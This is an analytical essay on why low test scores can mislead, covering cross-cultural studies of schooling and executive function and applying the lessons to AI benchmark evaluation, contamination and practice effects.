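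Gay and Cole were certain that the same people could have sorted cotton goods by where the cloth came from, then by whether someone had sewn it into clothes, then by whether it was clean. They didn't test this, but Cole and Scribner's *Culture and Thought* (1974) describes two studies that came close. In one, Mano rice farmers in Liberia sorted bowls of rice that differed in bowl size, type of rice and whether the rice was polished. The unschooled farmers were worse than schoolchildren at finding a second way to sort cards, but they re-sorted the rice about as well as the schoolchildren re-sorted the cards. In the other, Tiv children in Nigeria grouped familiar animals and plants. Six-year-olds found three or four ways to group them and eleven-year-olds found about six, with no consistent difference between children who attended school and those who didn't.

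The farmers could therefore sort one set of things in several ways, but many couldn't, or at least didn't, do so with cards whose features had no practical use. The rice bowls were both familiar and real objects, so the study can't show whether familiarity or the use of real objects helped.

### The same tests in four groups of children

Re-sorting cards is now a standard test of executive function, the mental control that lets people hold a goal in mind, resist an impulse and switch from one rule to another. Psychologists usually treat it as universal. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, point out that nearly all the evidence comes from industrialised countries where everyone goes to school. (They also retell the Kpelle experiment, though they have all the adults sorting once, where the original has 95%.)

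Four groups of children and teenagers took the same tests. There were 76 from the UK and 73 Tsimane from Bolivia, who attended school but often shared no language with their teachers. The other two groups came from closely related communities in Kunene, a region on the border of Namibia and Angola. One group had 70 children who went to good schools, and the other had 64 who had never been to school.

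In the card test, children sorted by one feature, such as colour, and then had to switch to another, such as shape. In a hand game named after Luria, they copied the experimenter's fist or open palm fifteen times, then had to make the opposite gesture fifteen times. They also repeated lists of words in the same order and in reverse order, and named as many animals or other familiar things as they could in two minutes.

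Kroupin and colleagues checked that the children had understood the tests and excluded those who failed the check. In the card test, a child had to sort correctly by the first rule, and in the hand game, a child had to copy the gestures. At least 90% of every group passed the check on every test except the reversed lists.

| | UK | Schooled Kunene | Tsimane | Unschooled Kunene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
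| Average age | 7.7 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 9.7 |
| Over age 10 and did not switch rules | none | 1 of 41 | 6 of 31 | 7 of 20 |
| Reversed at least two words | 100% | 91% | probably 50% | probably 22% |

Nearly all UK children switch rules by the age of five. Of the 20 unschooled children over ten, 7 did not switch, compared with 1 of 41 schooled children. The unschooled sample is small, but if school made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. Across all ages, the odds of switching were about 61 times lower for unschooled Kunene children than for UK children of the same age and sex. At that odds ratio, if 98% of a group of UK children switched, about 44% of a comparable unschooled group would. Still, 13 of the 20 older unschooled children did switch, so children can evidently learn to do this without school.

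When repeating words in order, 27 of the 76 UK children (35%) recalled more than four words, although the UK group was the youngest on average. Only 7 of the other 207 children (3%) did so. In the hand game, the unschooled Kunene children made about three fewer correct gestures out of fifteen than the UK children, after adjusting for age and sex.

The published paper gives 50% of the Tsimane and 22% of the unschooled Kunene children as failing to reverse two words, but these are probably the percentages who succeeded. The paper's discussion section reports that a large majority of children without good schooling did not manage the task. The paper also reports a difference between the two Kunene groups that would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times, which is far too strong a result for success rates of 91% and 78% in groups of this size.

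Three row labels are also misplaced in the table comparing the schooled Kunene children with everyone else. Subtracting the coefficients in the paper's other table shows where they belong. With the labels corrected, the schooled Kunene children did reliably better than their unschooled peers at switching rules and at the hand game, but not at naming things or repeating words in order.

### Whether the children were only new to tests

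A reviewer of Kroupin and colleagues' paper suggested that such tests may measure only how familiar people are with being tested, not anything lasting about the mind. Kroupin and colleagues call this view deflationary. The strongest evidence for it is that some gaps between schooled and unschooled people close easily. For example, illiterate adults reasoned accurately when the questions were about a distant planet.

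Gay and Cole found another gap of this sort, with the schooled people behind. They showed people piles of 10 to 100 stones for about ten seconds each. Kpelle adults estimated the numbers much more accurately than Yale students did. The experimenters then told the students how many stones were in one of the piles, and their estimates immediately became as good as those of the Kpelle adults. Whatever the students had lacked, one fact was enough to supply it. (Nobody tried telling the Kpelle adults, who might have improved too.)

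Kroupin and colleagues reply that the children in their study understood the tasks but still differed greatly, and that some of the gaps persisted after repeated instruction. This reply is stronger for some tests than for others.

The argument is most convincing for the task of repeating words in order. A child who correctly repeats three words has understood the task, and the task is the same with five words. Other research suggests that people can hold only about four items in mind without a trick such as silently rehearsing them. The UK children may have learned such tricks while the others had not, though Kroupin and colleagues admit that their results don't prove this.

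Results from reversing a list are harder to judge. Each child heard the instructions up to four times, with examples, and a two-word list is too short to strain anyone's memory. Either many of the children never understood what the stranger wanted, or they weren't used to treating words as objects to rearrange. Repeating an explanation helps only if it addresses the misunderstanding, and some of Luria's villagers also kept refusing after several repetitions.

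For switching rules, the reply is weaker than it looks, because sorting correctly by colour shows only that a child understood the colour rule. The child may not have understood the later request to drop that rule and sort by shape. A child might reasonably think that the first way was right and that the adult was now testing whether they would stick to it. Asking each child to state the new rule before sorting would have been a better check.

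### The letters of 2026

Two letters about the study appeared in April 2026. In *The case for contextually grounded executive function measurement*, Mazzaferro, Obradović and colleagues (2026) argued that tests developed in Western settings do not validly measure executive function elsewhere. They thought Kroupin's team had only added to the evidence that badly fitting tests miss what children can do. Earlier, when Obradović and colleagues developed tests for low- and middle-income countries, they took a failure to switch rules as a sign that the child had not understood, and dropped the card test from their set.

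In *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026) accept that testers should translate carefully and use familiar examples, but they object to using only tasks that suit what children already do comfortably. Their example is a Himba girl who herds animals now but may soon go to school. A herding task would show how well she controls her attention today, while the standard tests may show how well she would cope with the demands of school. If testers discard every task she does badly on, they will lose that information.

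Both teams are explaining the same failure to switch. In the formula score = u × c, Obradović's team put it into u (understanding), while Kroupin's team put it into c (ability). Kroupin's team are right that the failure is worth recording whatever its cause, since a teacher will have to deal with it either way, but this doesn't establish the cause. In *Principles for Adapting Assessments of Executive Function across Cultural Contexts*, Jukes, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) warn that children's cultural preferences may conflict with a test's assumptions, such as that children will follow an adult's pointless rule. Kroupin's team answer that readiness to follow such rules may be part of the skill that schools demand.

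In the other letter, *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, Niebaum (2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that scores rose with age outside the UK too, including among the children who had never been to school. This challenges the deflationary view, because those children weren't getting more used to tests as they grew up. They may have been getting less shy of strangers, but more likely the tests measure some ability that develops without school.

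Niebaum also compared the scores with marks in mathematics and reading for the two schooled groups outside the UK. Of 18 associations, 17 were statistically significant. After adjustment for years of schooling, only six were still significant, although Niebaum described many of the associations as persisting. The marks also came from tests, which makes them less helpful for deciding between the two views. A child who is at ease with testing might do better on all of these tests.

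### How much of the difference comes from school

Joseph Henrich, a co-author of the study, told the Harvard Gazette that the results suggest "it's really about schooling". The interview, *Taking a second look at executive function*, describes Kunene as a kind of natural experiment, because some communities there have schools and others don't. This is a good comparison, but communities with schools may also differ in wealth, closeness to towns or how often strangers visit.

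School also can't explain all of the results. Very few of the schooled Kunene children recalled more than four words, and on average they recalled slightly fewer than Tsimane children of the same age and sex, whose schooling was worse. After adjustment for age and sex, the schooled Kunene children named less than two more things in two minutes than their unschooled peers, but about 13 fewer than the UK children. Something else about growing up in the UK must matter more on these two tests. On the naming test, it may be vocabulary.

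Where every child goes to school, researchers can hardly separate the effects of schooling from those of age. Scribner pointed out that they can do so where school is not compulsory, and she used this in her work with the Kpelle. Cole and Scribner recount that she asked people to group 25 familiar objects, such as foods, hunting tools and sewing things. Unschooled children of 10 to 14 grouped them much as six-year-olds did, while schoolchildren of the same age grouped them partly by category. School was evidently not the only way to acquire this habit, because unschooled adults grouped the objects by category at least as well as those schoolchildren, especially if they worked for cash or lived near a road.

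Literacy is another possible cause, but in most places the people who can read are the people who went to school. In *The Psychology of Literacy*, Scribner and Cole (1981) studied an exception. The Vai of Liberia have their own script, in which each character stands for a syllable. They learn it from friends and relatives rather than at school, and use it mainly for letters and records. Some Vai also learn to read the Quran in Arabic, and others learn English at school. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who could read but had never attended a Western-style school with people who had attended one, and with unschooled people who could not read.

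Learning the Vai script helped people with tasks close to what they used it for, but did not make them better at abstract reasoning in general. For example, people who wrote letters in Vai gave fuller instructions for a board game to someone who wasn't there. Those who had memorised the Quran did better at recalling lists that grew by one word at a time, which resembles how they had learned the text. Schooling had wider effects, particularly when people had to explain their answers, as teachers often ask pupils to do. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so some of the differences may have existed beforehand. But the pattern suggests that each kind of practice mostly builds the skills it uses.

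Schools may also teach something narrower than the skill a test is meant to measure. Gay and Cole watched a class in which the teacher asked, "Six is two times what number?" The children heard "six", "two" and "times" and shouted "twelve". Another child knew at once what two times six was, but had to count to find how many eggs fit in a carton with two rows of six. These children were familiar with a kind of test question but had not learned the arithmetic behind it, the opposite of the farmer who can re-sort rice but not cards.

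There is much stronger evidence that schooling raises scores on intelligence tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people. They used only studies with some protection against the obvious objection that cleverer people stay at school longer. There were three designs:

- Some studies compared people who had the same test score when young but then had different amounts of schooling. Each extra year went with about 1.2 IQ points.
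- Others used changes in the law that kept pupils at school for longer. The gain was about 2.1 points a year.
- Others compared children of almost the same age whose birthdays fell on either side of the cutoff for starting school. The gain was about 5.2 points a year.

These effects are large, but one can't multiply them by ten to estimate the effect of ten years at school. The studies mostly measured the effect of one more year on people who already had several, and the gains from each year may not accumulate. The studies also show that an IQ gap between schooled and unschooled groups can't be taken as the difference in how they would score after the same education.

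A rise in IQ could mean that school improves reasoning in general, or that it improves separate skills that the tests happen to use. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) studied this question in 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took further tests at about 70. The data best fitted a model in which education improves particular skills directly, without raising general ability. The study covered one group from one country, so it doesn't settle the question, but it agrees with what Scribner and Cole found among the Vai.

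### A third verdict

A low score can therefore justify a third conclusion besides "capable" and "incapable", which is that the test-taker lacks a skill but could learn it. In that case, the score is accurate about the skill but does not support the usual inference that the test-taker lacks much else.

The formula can be extended to show what the verdict requires. Let s be the chance that a test-taker has the particular learned skill that the task needs, and g the chance that someone with that skill, who has understood the task, then succeeds. The old c is the product of these, so

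score = u × s × g.

When unfamiliar instructions hide an ability, u is low. When people lack a wider ability, such as general control of attention, g is low. The third verdict applies when u and g are high and s is low. For example, the invented values u = 0.9, s = 0.5 and g = 0.9 give a score of about 40%, but many other combinations give the same score.

To reach the third verdict, a tester therefore needs evidence beyond the score. Explaining the task better should raise the score only a little, which suggests that u was already high. People who get the relevant experience should acquire the skill, and people without that experience should still do well on other tasks that draw on the same wider ability. Without this evidence, "it just hasn't learned that yet" is an unsupported excuse, just like "it didn't take the task as intended".

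The unschooled children in Kunene meet these conditions fairly well. Nearly all of their schooled peers over ten could switch rules, so the skill is probably learnable there. For evidence of wider ability, Kroupin and colleagues cite a test of flexible thinking with less arbitrary rules, on which mostly unschooled adults outperformed schooled Westerners. The evidence is weakest for u, because it is unclear whether the children understood the request to switch.

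It is also hard to show that a skill is absent rather than unused. Cole and Scribner describe an experiment in which Kpelle children had to learn which cards the experimenter called correct, for example the red ones. A child who looks for a rule gets about half the cards right by luck and then suddenly gets them all right, while a child who memorises the cards one by one improves gradually. Children of 12 to 14 showed the sudden jump whether or not they were at school, but unschooled children of six to eight improved gradually. When Gay and Cole used so many different cards that memorising was useless, young unschooled children found the rule too. They already had the skill, but memorising was easier when there were only a few cards.

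Learning a skill does not always improve other abilities. Niebaum and Munakata (2022), in *Why doesn't executive function training improve academic achievement?*, start from the finding that children who practise executive function tasks generally don't do better at school. If the tests measured a broad ability directly, we would expect practice on them to have broader benefits.

### An AI model at an unfamiliar interface

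Suppose an AI model has learned to use computers mostly by typing commands. A hospital asks it to book appointments in an old program that it can operate only by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. It misses buttons, doesn't notice that it has to scroll, and completes 10% of the bookings. Clearer instructions don't help. When the hospital's engineers let it make the same bookings by typed command, it completes 95%.

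The model evidently understands appointments and can plan the steps, but it lacks skill with this kind of screen. If a few hundred practice bookings fix the problem, the third verdict is right. Otherwise, the problem may be more basic, perhaps in how well the model perceives layouts, and the tester should expect trouble with other programs too.

Whether a score is accurate depends on which ability it is meant to measure. The 10% was misleading as a measure of whether the model could manage bookings, since the typed commands revealed that it already could, but it was correct as a measure of whether the model could use the program. The same ambiguity affects the 42% that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored on CORE-Bench. That score was a very inaccurate measure of whether the model could reproduce scientific papers, but it may have been a fair measure of how well the model worked in the standard harness.

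The third verdict is little help to the hospital until someone retrains the model or replaces the program. It is a concern for anyone testing whether a model is dangerous, because the lack of an easily learned skill offers protection only until somebody teaches it to the model. An attacker might not even need to teach the skill if they can give the model an interface it already knows.

### Competence outside the test

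Low-scoring children's everyday responsibilities are the strongest reason to doubt that they have a general deficit. Taken literally, the card test scores mean that 7 of 20 unschooled Kunene children over ten have less mental control than a typical British five-year-old. But few people would give a five-year-old the responsibilities that Kroupin and colleagues describe for ten-year-olds in rural Kunene, who look after livestock and younger siblings and fetch food and firewood.

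Henrich adds that people there can name the cows in a herd and tell from a cow's face who owns it, and bets that children in Boston would be terrible at this. Cole and Scribner made the same point half a century earlier, comparing a Swazi herder's memory for cattle with a Los Angeles ten-year-old's memory for baseball cards. Each would find the other's memory astonishing. These examples are persuasive, but they are observations and thought experiments, without scores. They show that people can remember a great deal about things that matter to them, but not that the same people could remember a list of unrelated words, as the test required.

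Researchers have started to collect evidence of everyday competence more systematically. *Executive Function from Observation and Reflection Tool (EFFORT)* (Obradović, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of questions that ask adults who know a child how the child behaves in daily life. The researchers tried out the questions in seven countries. Such reports have their own biases, since a parent and a teacher may expect different things, but they draw on months of observation rather than a half-hour test given by a stranger.

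An AI model's record of use is a partial equivalent to a child's daily life as evidence of ability. If a model fails a planning test but thousands of people rely on it to plan and carry out long programming jobs, the test has probably missed something. But the record is less informative than a child's daily life. Users soon learn which jobs a model does badly and stop giving it those, so its failures become rarer without any change in its ability. They also correct its mistakes as they go, so a finished job may owe a lot to the person who supervised it. A ten-year-old herding goats alone gets no such help and has to handle whatever problems come up.

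A more basic difference between children and AI models is what a tester can assume about them. Kroupin and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that any group of children is competent in its own surroundings, unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Children everywhere share the same biology, and a community whose children could not control their attention would soon be in trouble. A tester cannot assume this about a new AI model, which may write excellent programs and still lack some ability that every human programmer has. Success at one kind of work is therefore weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's. A tester can nearly take g, the wider ability, for granted in a Himba child, but has to measure it in a model by using other tasks that need it.

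## Practice, coaching and teaching as tests of hidden ability

The Yale students judged piles of stones as well as the Kpelle adults once they had heard a single number. One number can't have taught them to compare piles, so they must already have been able to do it. If they had needed a year of lessons to catch up, the ability would more likely have come from the lessons.

The same reasoning applies to any low score. If a little practice with a test genre closes a gap, the ability was probably already there, but if closing it takes long teaching, the teaching probably built the ability. In the formula score = u × s × g, an hour of practice can plausibly raise u (understanding of the task) and perhaps s (a narrow skill the task needs), but is unlikely to raise g (the wider ability) much.

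A score that rises after brief practice may reflect new learning rather than hidden ability, because people can learn some skills from scratch in ten minutes. It may also rise because the test-taker remembers the answers. A test-taker who gets the wrong kind of practice may keep scoring low even if they have the ability. A tester therefore needs to know what the practice contained as well as how much there was.

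### Taking a test again

The smallest amount of practice is taking a test once and then taking it again. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) reports that as many as 25% to 50% of applicants in some workplaces and schools retake cognitive ability tests. It also pools the results of many retesting studies, and *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) gives the average gain in that analysis as 0.24 standard deviations over 75 samples. That is between three and four IQ points, enough to move someone from the middle of the field to about the 60th percentile.

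*Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 122 studies with 153,185 people and found that scores rose with retesting but did not improve further after the third test. On tests of working memory, which ask people to hold information in mind while using it, scores rose by 0.28 standard deviations from the first test to the second and kept rising until the fourth.

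These gains are small compared with some of the gaps between groups. The rural Tswana children in Malda's study scored 2.2 standard deviations below the Afrikaans children on Raven's matrices, about nine times the average gain from a retest. But most people in the retest studies had probably taken plenty of tests before, so the averages measure what a practised test-taker gains from one more test. Someone who has never seen this kind of puzzle might gain much more.

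Scharfen, Jansen and Holling set out psychologists' three explanations for the gains. Taking the test may improve the ability itself, although they think this unlikely for a complex ability. It may remove obstacles such as anxiety or unfamiliarity with the materials and answer format, which makes the second score more accurate. Or people may learn tricks and remember details that help only on this test, which makes the second score less accurate.

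Changing the questions helps to separate these explanations. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reports average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people retake the identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take a different version, so a little over half of the gain remains with new questions. But if the new questions differ only on the surface, people often gain almost as much as they would from the identical test. They seem to recognise the problems and remember how they solved them.

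Another check is whether retest scores predict later performance. *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* followed applicants who retook a cognitive ability test and scored half a standard deviation higher. Part of this rise may be regression to the mean, because people who retake a selection test have usually failed it, some because they had a bad day. Among applicants with the same score, those who passed at the first attempt later did better in their studies than those who passed at the second, so points gained by retaking the test were apparently a weaker sign of academic success. On a separate test of knowledge, however, the second score was the better predictor.

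### Teaching to the test

A coach can raise pupils' scores by drilling them in the types of question a test uses, but few people would conclude that the pupils have become more intelligent. For the same reason, improvement after practice does not by itself show that a test-taker had hidden ability. The usual response is a transfer test, which checks whether the improvement extends to something the test-taker did not practise.

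One version uses the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call what the tests have in common general ability, or g (a narrower use of the letter than in the formula), and some tests reflect it more strongly than others. If practice raised general ability, scores should rise most on the tests that reflect it most strongly. *Score gains on g-loaded tests: No g* (2007) found that they rose least on those tests. Filip Lievens and colleagues likewise found that when people retook a test, their second scores reflected general ability less, and memory more, than their first scores did.

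This is good evidence that retaking a test doesn't make people cleverer. It also counts against the idea that retesting mainly removes obstacles, because removing them should make the test a better measure of ability. For people who are used to tests, most of the gain probably comes from tricks and memory. The result is weaker evidence about people who are new to testing, since they have more obstacles to remove.

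The Kpelle children who had to work out which cards the experimenter called correct also took a kind of transfer test, in which each child solved three such problems in a row. For some children the relevant feature stayed the same, so if the red cards had been correct, another colour would be correct next time. For others it changed, for example from colour to number.

Cole and Scribner report that when the feature stayed the same, children of 12 to 14 solved each problem faster than the one before. Unschooled children of six to eight improved only a little, needing 8.5 tries on average for their first colour problem, 7.2 for the second and 6.9 for the third. When the feature changed, nobody improved between the first problem and the third.

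If the children had only been getting used to the test, they should have become faster in both conditions. Cole and Scribner concluded that the older children had learned which feature to watch. But a child who has just learned to watch colour may be slower to notice number, which could have hidden a benefit from growing familiarity with the test. Three problems is also very little practice, as Cole and Scribner point out.

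### Teaching during the test

Some psychologists have made teaching part of the test, a method called dynamic testing. Resing (2013), in *Dynamic Testing and Individualized Instruction*, traces it to Vygotsky, Luria's collaborator, and to the Israeli psychologist Reuven Feuerstein. Vygotsky described two children who, working alone, could both solve problems meant for eight-year-olds. Given a leading question or the first step of a solution, one could solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds and the other only those for nine-year-olds. He thought what a child could do with help was "a more helpful clue than mental age" to how the child would progress.

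In Feuerstein's version, called mediated learning experience, a teacher works through problems with the learner and points out ways to approach them, such as comparing the options before choosing. *Effects of mediated learning experience on Raven's matrices scores* (Skuy, Gewer and colleagues, 2002) tested this method with first-year psychology students in South Africa. An earlier study had found that White students there scored one to two standard deviations higher than African students on Raven's matrices.

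Skuy and colleagues gave the test twice to 70 African and 28 non-African students. Between the two tests, randomly chosen students from both groups received the teaching. The taught students improved more than the untaught ones, and the African students gained significantly more from the teaching than the non-African students.

Because students were assigned to the teaching at random, it must have caused the extra improvement, which seeing the test twice can't explain. The difference between the groups is harder to interpret. The non-African students may have started with fewer mistakes left to correct, which would have limited their gains, and there were only 28 of them. Everyone also retook the same test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students could apply what they had learned to anything else. *Raven's test performance of sub-Saharan Africans*, a 2010 review, found that scores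 on Raven's matrices in the region agree relatively poorly with other measures of the same ability, which is a reason for caution about both the gap and the gains.

A study in Tanzania used much less teaching. In *Hidden intellectual potential in rural Tanzania school children*, Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues (2002) tested several hundred children near the town of Bagamoyo on sorting, syllogisms and Twenty Questions, gave them brief lessons in the skills involved, and tested them again. Scores rose, and a child's first score only weakly predicted the second. If the first test had measured a settled ability, a few minutes of teaching should not have changed the children's ranking so much. But an unreliable test would also change the ranking, so the size of the change means little without a comparison group that takes the test twice and gets no lessons.

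Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko later used the method in American schools. In *Dynamic Instruction for and Assessment of Developing Expertise in Four Ethnic Groups* (Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues, 2007), about 1,500 fourth-grade children studied mathematics under seven arrangements. Dynamic teaching tended to narrow the gap between minority and other children. The team assigned whole schools to each arrangement, so differences between schools may have affected the results.

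For some of these children, the testers also counted how many prompts each one needed to reach a solution. This count is more informative than a pass or fail because it distinguishes a child who needs one prompt from a child who needs eight, both of whom fail the ordinary test.

Sternberg and his colleagues argue that tests of ability and tests of school achievement measure the same kind of thing, which they call developing expertise. Even puzzles with abstract shapes test skills that Western schools teach. If they are right, a child with a low score may have no finished ability that the test missed, only skills at different stages of development. Teaching always both uses those skills and adds to them, so improvement after practice may not reveal an ability that was already there. They don't deny that people differ in how fast they learn, so the number of prompts a child needs would still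 be informative as a measure of how far the child has to go.

### Doses of practice for a model

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which introduced a set of animal-style tests for AI, points out that psychologists who compare animals take into account each animal's previous training and its familiarity with the apparatus. Researchers who compare AI systems have to consider practice for the same reason. Two learning methods that have had different training can't be compared on test scores alone, because the scores also reflect the training.

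A tester can give a language model practice in three main ways. Worked examples placed in the prompt just before the question give the least practice and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning gives more practice by continuing the model's training on example tasks with their answers, which changes the parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely.

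Reinforcement learning is the hardest of these to classify. A model that never succeeds earns no reward for success and so has little to learn from, which is why early training mostly makes existing but rare behaviour more common. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts may come to solve it nearly every time. Over many rounds, however, training can build on each success until the model does things the original would practically never have done.

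The practice must not include the test itself. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes several forms of contamination. Training data may contain exact copies of test questions, paraphrases that a search for matching text will miss, or material from other datasets built from the test. A paraphrase can do as much harm as the original, just as people who retake a test gain nearly as much from questions changed only on the surface as from identical ones.

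Checking for contamination therefore takes a lot of work. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, searching for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Outsiders can't run such checks on most leading models because their developers don't publish the training data.

### Giving every model the same practice

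Some models are better prepared for a test than others, even without contamination (test questions in the training data). Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A developer might mix thousands of questions and answers into the training data, or choose the data by checking which mixture gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers don't regard this as cheating, and they doubt that anyone could detect or prevent it, but it makes scores hard to compare.

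They tested 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions about many school and university subjects, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. Around November 2023, developers' reports began to mention practices that might amount to training on the test task, so the team compared models from before and after that date. They fitted this equation:

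A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε.

A is a model's accuracy and C is the computation used in its original training. The constant cₑ is the point where accuracy starts to rise above r, the score from guessing, and α is how steeply it then rises. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is noise. The important number is θ, the newer models' lead over older ones that used the same amount of computation.

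Before any extra training, the newer models led the older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the lead on both benchmarks was half a percentage point, which chance could easily explain. The older models had gained much more than the newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had this kind of practice.

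Every model had five worked examples in its prompt from the start, but these were evidently not enough practice to put the older models on equal terms.

The team also tried to produce the lead artificially by fine-tuning copies of the older models and comparing them with the originals. The copies led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. When the copies and the originals then received the full training, the lead disappeared again.

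Their most informative experiment changed only the format of the questions. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually work by completion. As in Hu and Frank's less demanding method, the tester compares the probabilities of the possible answers, and the model never sees them as a list. In the multiple-choice format, the model sees all four and has to pick one. The newer models' lead, in percentage points, was as follows:

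| Test | Completion | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after identical training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models were better than the older ones at picking answers from a list, but they had learned no more science. When the team put MMLU questions in the completion format, the newer models' lead on MMLU also shrank to less than a point. Memorised answers probably don't explain the original lead, because a model that had memorised them should have done well in either format.

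*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed one model through its training and recorded when it began to retrieve facts in each question format. Completing a sentence and filling in a blank worked after about 70,000 steps, open questions after 85,000 and multiple choice after 99,000. Multiple-choice questions containing "not" took 868,000 steps. For most of its training, the model would have failed a negated question about a fact it could supply when completing a sentence.

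The case that practice revealed existing knowledge is strong for MMLU. It is weaker for GSM8K, because a model could learn a lot of mathematics by working through 600,000 problems. If one class has studied French and another hasn't, both may reach the same level after a long French course, despite having started at different levels. Similarly, the newer models may really have been better at mathematics before the experiment because their developers had already taught them some. The experiment does show that they had no detectable advantage in how much they could achieve once every model had the same training.

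### How rankings change

Equal practice changed the comparison between three families of open models. Before the extra training, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than the Llama 2 models, and the Pythia models did no better than chance at any size. After it, all three families performed about equally well for the amount of computation used to train them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also estimate that, after this adjustment, the improvement since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of computation was only about a sixth as large as it had seemed.

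In a follow-up study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended this to many more tests. They fine-tuned each of 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks before testing it. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the benchmarks agreed. Tau is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.

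Without the training, tau averaged 0.52, which means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time. With the training, it averaged 0.76, or 88% of the time. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the earlier disagreement apparently came from differences in preparation that had looked like differences in talent.

The models' order after five rounds of fine-tuning reflects something they already had. Zhang and colleagues measured the base models' perplexity, or how badly they predict ordinary text, before the fine-tuning. The base models that predicted text better also tended to score higher on the benchmarks afterward. Zhang and colleagues use this result to answer the objection that fine-tuning creates this agreement by overwriting whatever made the models different.

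When the models were equally prepared, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in their scores. In people, practice makes scores depend less on general ability, so this result seems to conflict with the research on people. But the largest model in this study had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, a far wider range than exists among human test-takers, and differences that large are bound to make a common factor stand out. The team also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had worked oddly, for instance by failing to improve many of the models. This may have made the results a little more consistent.

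### Revealing an ability or creating one

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also varied the dose. Using only the older models, they looked for the amount of original training computation at which MMLU scores began to rise above chance:

| Practice questions | Computation needed to beat chance (units of 10²⁰ operations) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 130 |
| 6,400 | 56 |
| 16,000 | 11 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 |

Without practice, the ability appeared only once models were about the size of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. With 64,000 practice questions, it appeared in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Researchers had described such abilities as emergent, meaning they appear abruptly once models reach a certain size. Here that size depended on how much practice the tester had given the models.

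The table shows no sign of a threshold number of examples below which practice reveals an ability and above which it creates one. Sternberg's view of ability suggests that no such threshold exists. Still, some features of the practice make one interpretation much more likely than the other.

If a model goes from guessing to 70% on a test of 10,000 four-option questions after seeing 100 such questions with answers on other subjects, it must already have had nearly all the knowledge it needed. The 100 answers carry at most 200 bits of information, while scoring 70% on the test requires more than 6,000 bits of information about its answers. This argument works for facts but not for every skill, because a short rule can generate any number of answers. A handful of examples might teach a model a simple code, for instance.

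The practice questions for MMLU came from other tests, and the same practice also removed the newer models' lead on ARC and HellaSwag. Practice that shares a test's format but not its subject matter can hardly supply the answers, whereas practice on very similar questions can. People keep most of the benefit of such practice even when the questions are superficially reworded.

A model that has learned only to imitate the practice material should fail when the tester asks for the same knowledge in another format. Success in a new format is therefore good evidence of a real ability, but failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because the new format may be unfamiliar too. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, facts that the model could retrieve in one format often did not become available in another at the expected time. The share that did was 72% for multiple-choice questions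 but only 32% for sentence completion.

If the practice alone created the ability, it should also do so in weaker models. But the smallest models still scored no better than guessing on MMLU after 64,000 practice questions, so the larger models must have gained something from their earlier training. That might have been a better capacity to learn rather than existing knowledge.

These criteria can conflict. Zhang and colleagues used up to 50,000 examples from each benchmark's own training questions, so the training was neither small nor unrelated to the test. They therefore describe what they measure as a model's potential, and recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use. That seems right, because a model with high potential may still be useless to someone who needs it now.

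### Training in tests for dangerous skills

When a skill is dangerous, how easily someone could do the training often matters more than whether the training revealed the ability or created it. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable data and computers can fine-tune it, so a skill that appears after 500 examples is a present danger. If people can only send prompts to the model, the relevant test conditions are the best prompts and harnesses they could devise, unless the company also sells fine-tuning or someone steals the parameters.

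Testers could therefore replace the single score with a curve showing a model's results with no practice and after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The curve would show how much practice the model needs, much as Sternberg's count of prompts showed how much help a child needed. A model that stays at zero throughout is much more reassuring than one that starts at zero and reaches 60% after 100 examples.

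All the Pythia models scored at chance on MMLU before the extra practice, although the larger ones had acquired knowledge that they could not yet express as a choice between four letters. A tester who relied on those starting scores would have wrongly concluded that making the models larger brought no benefit.

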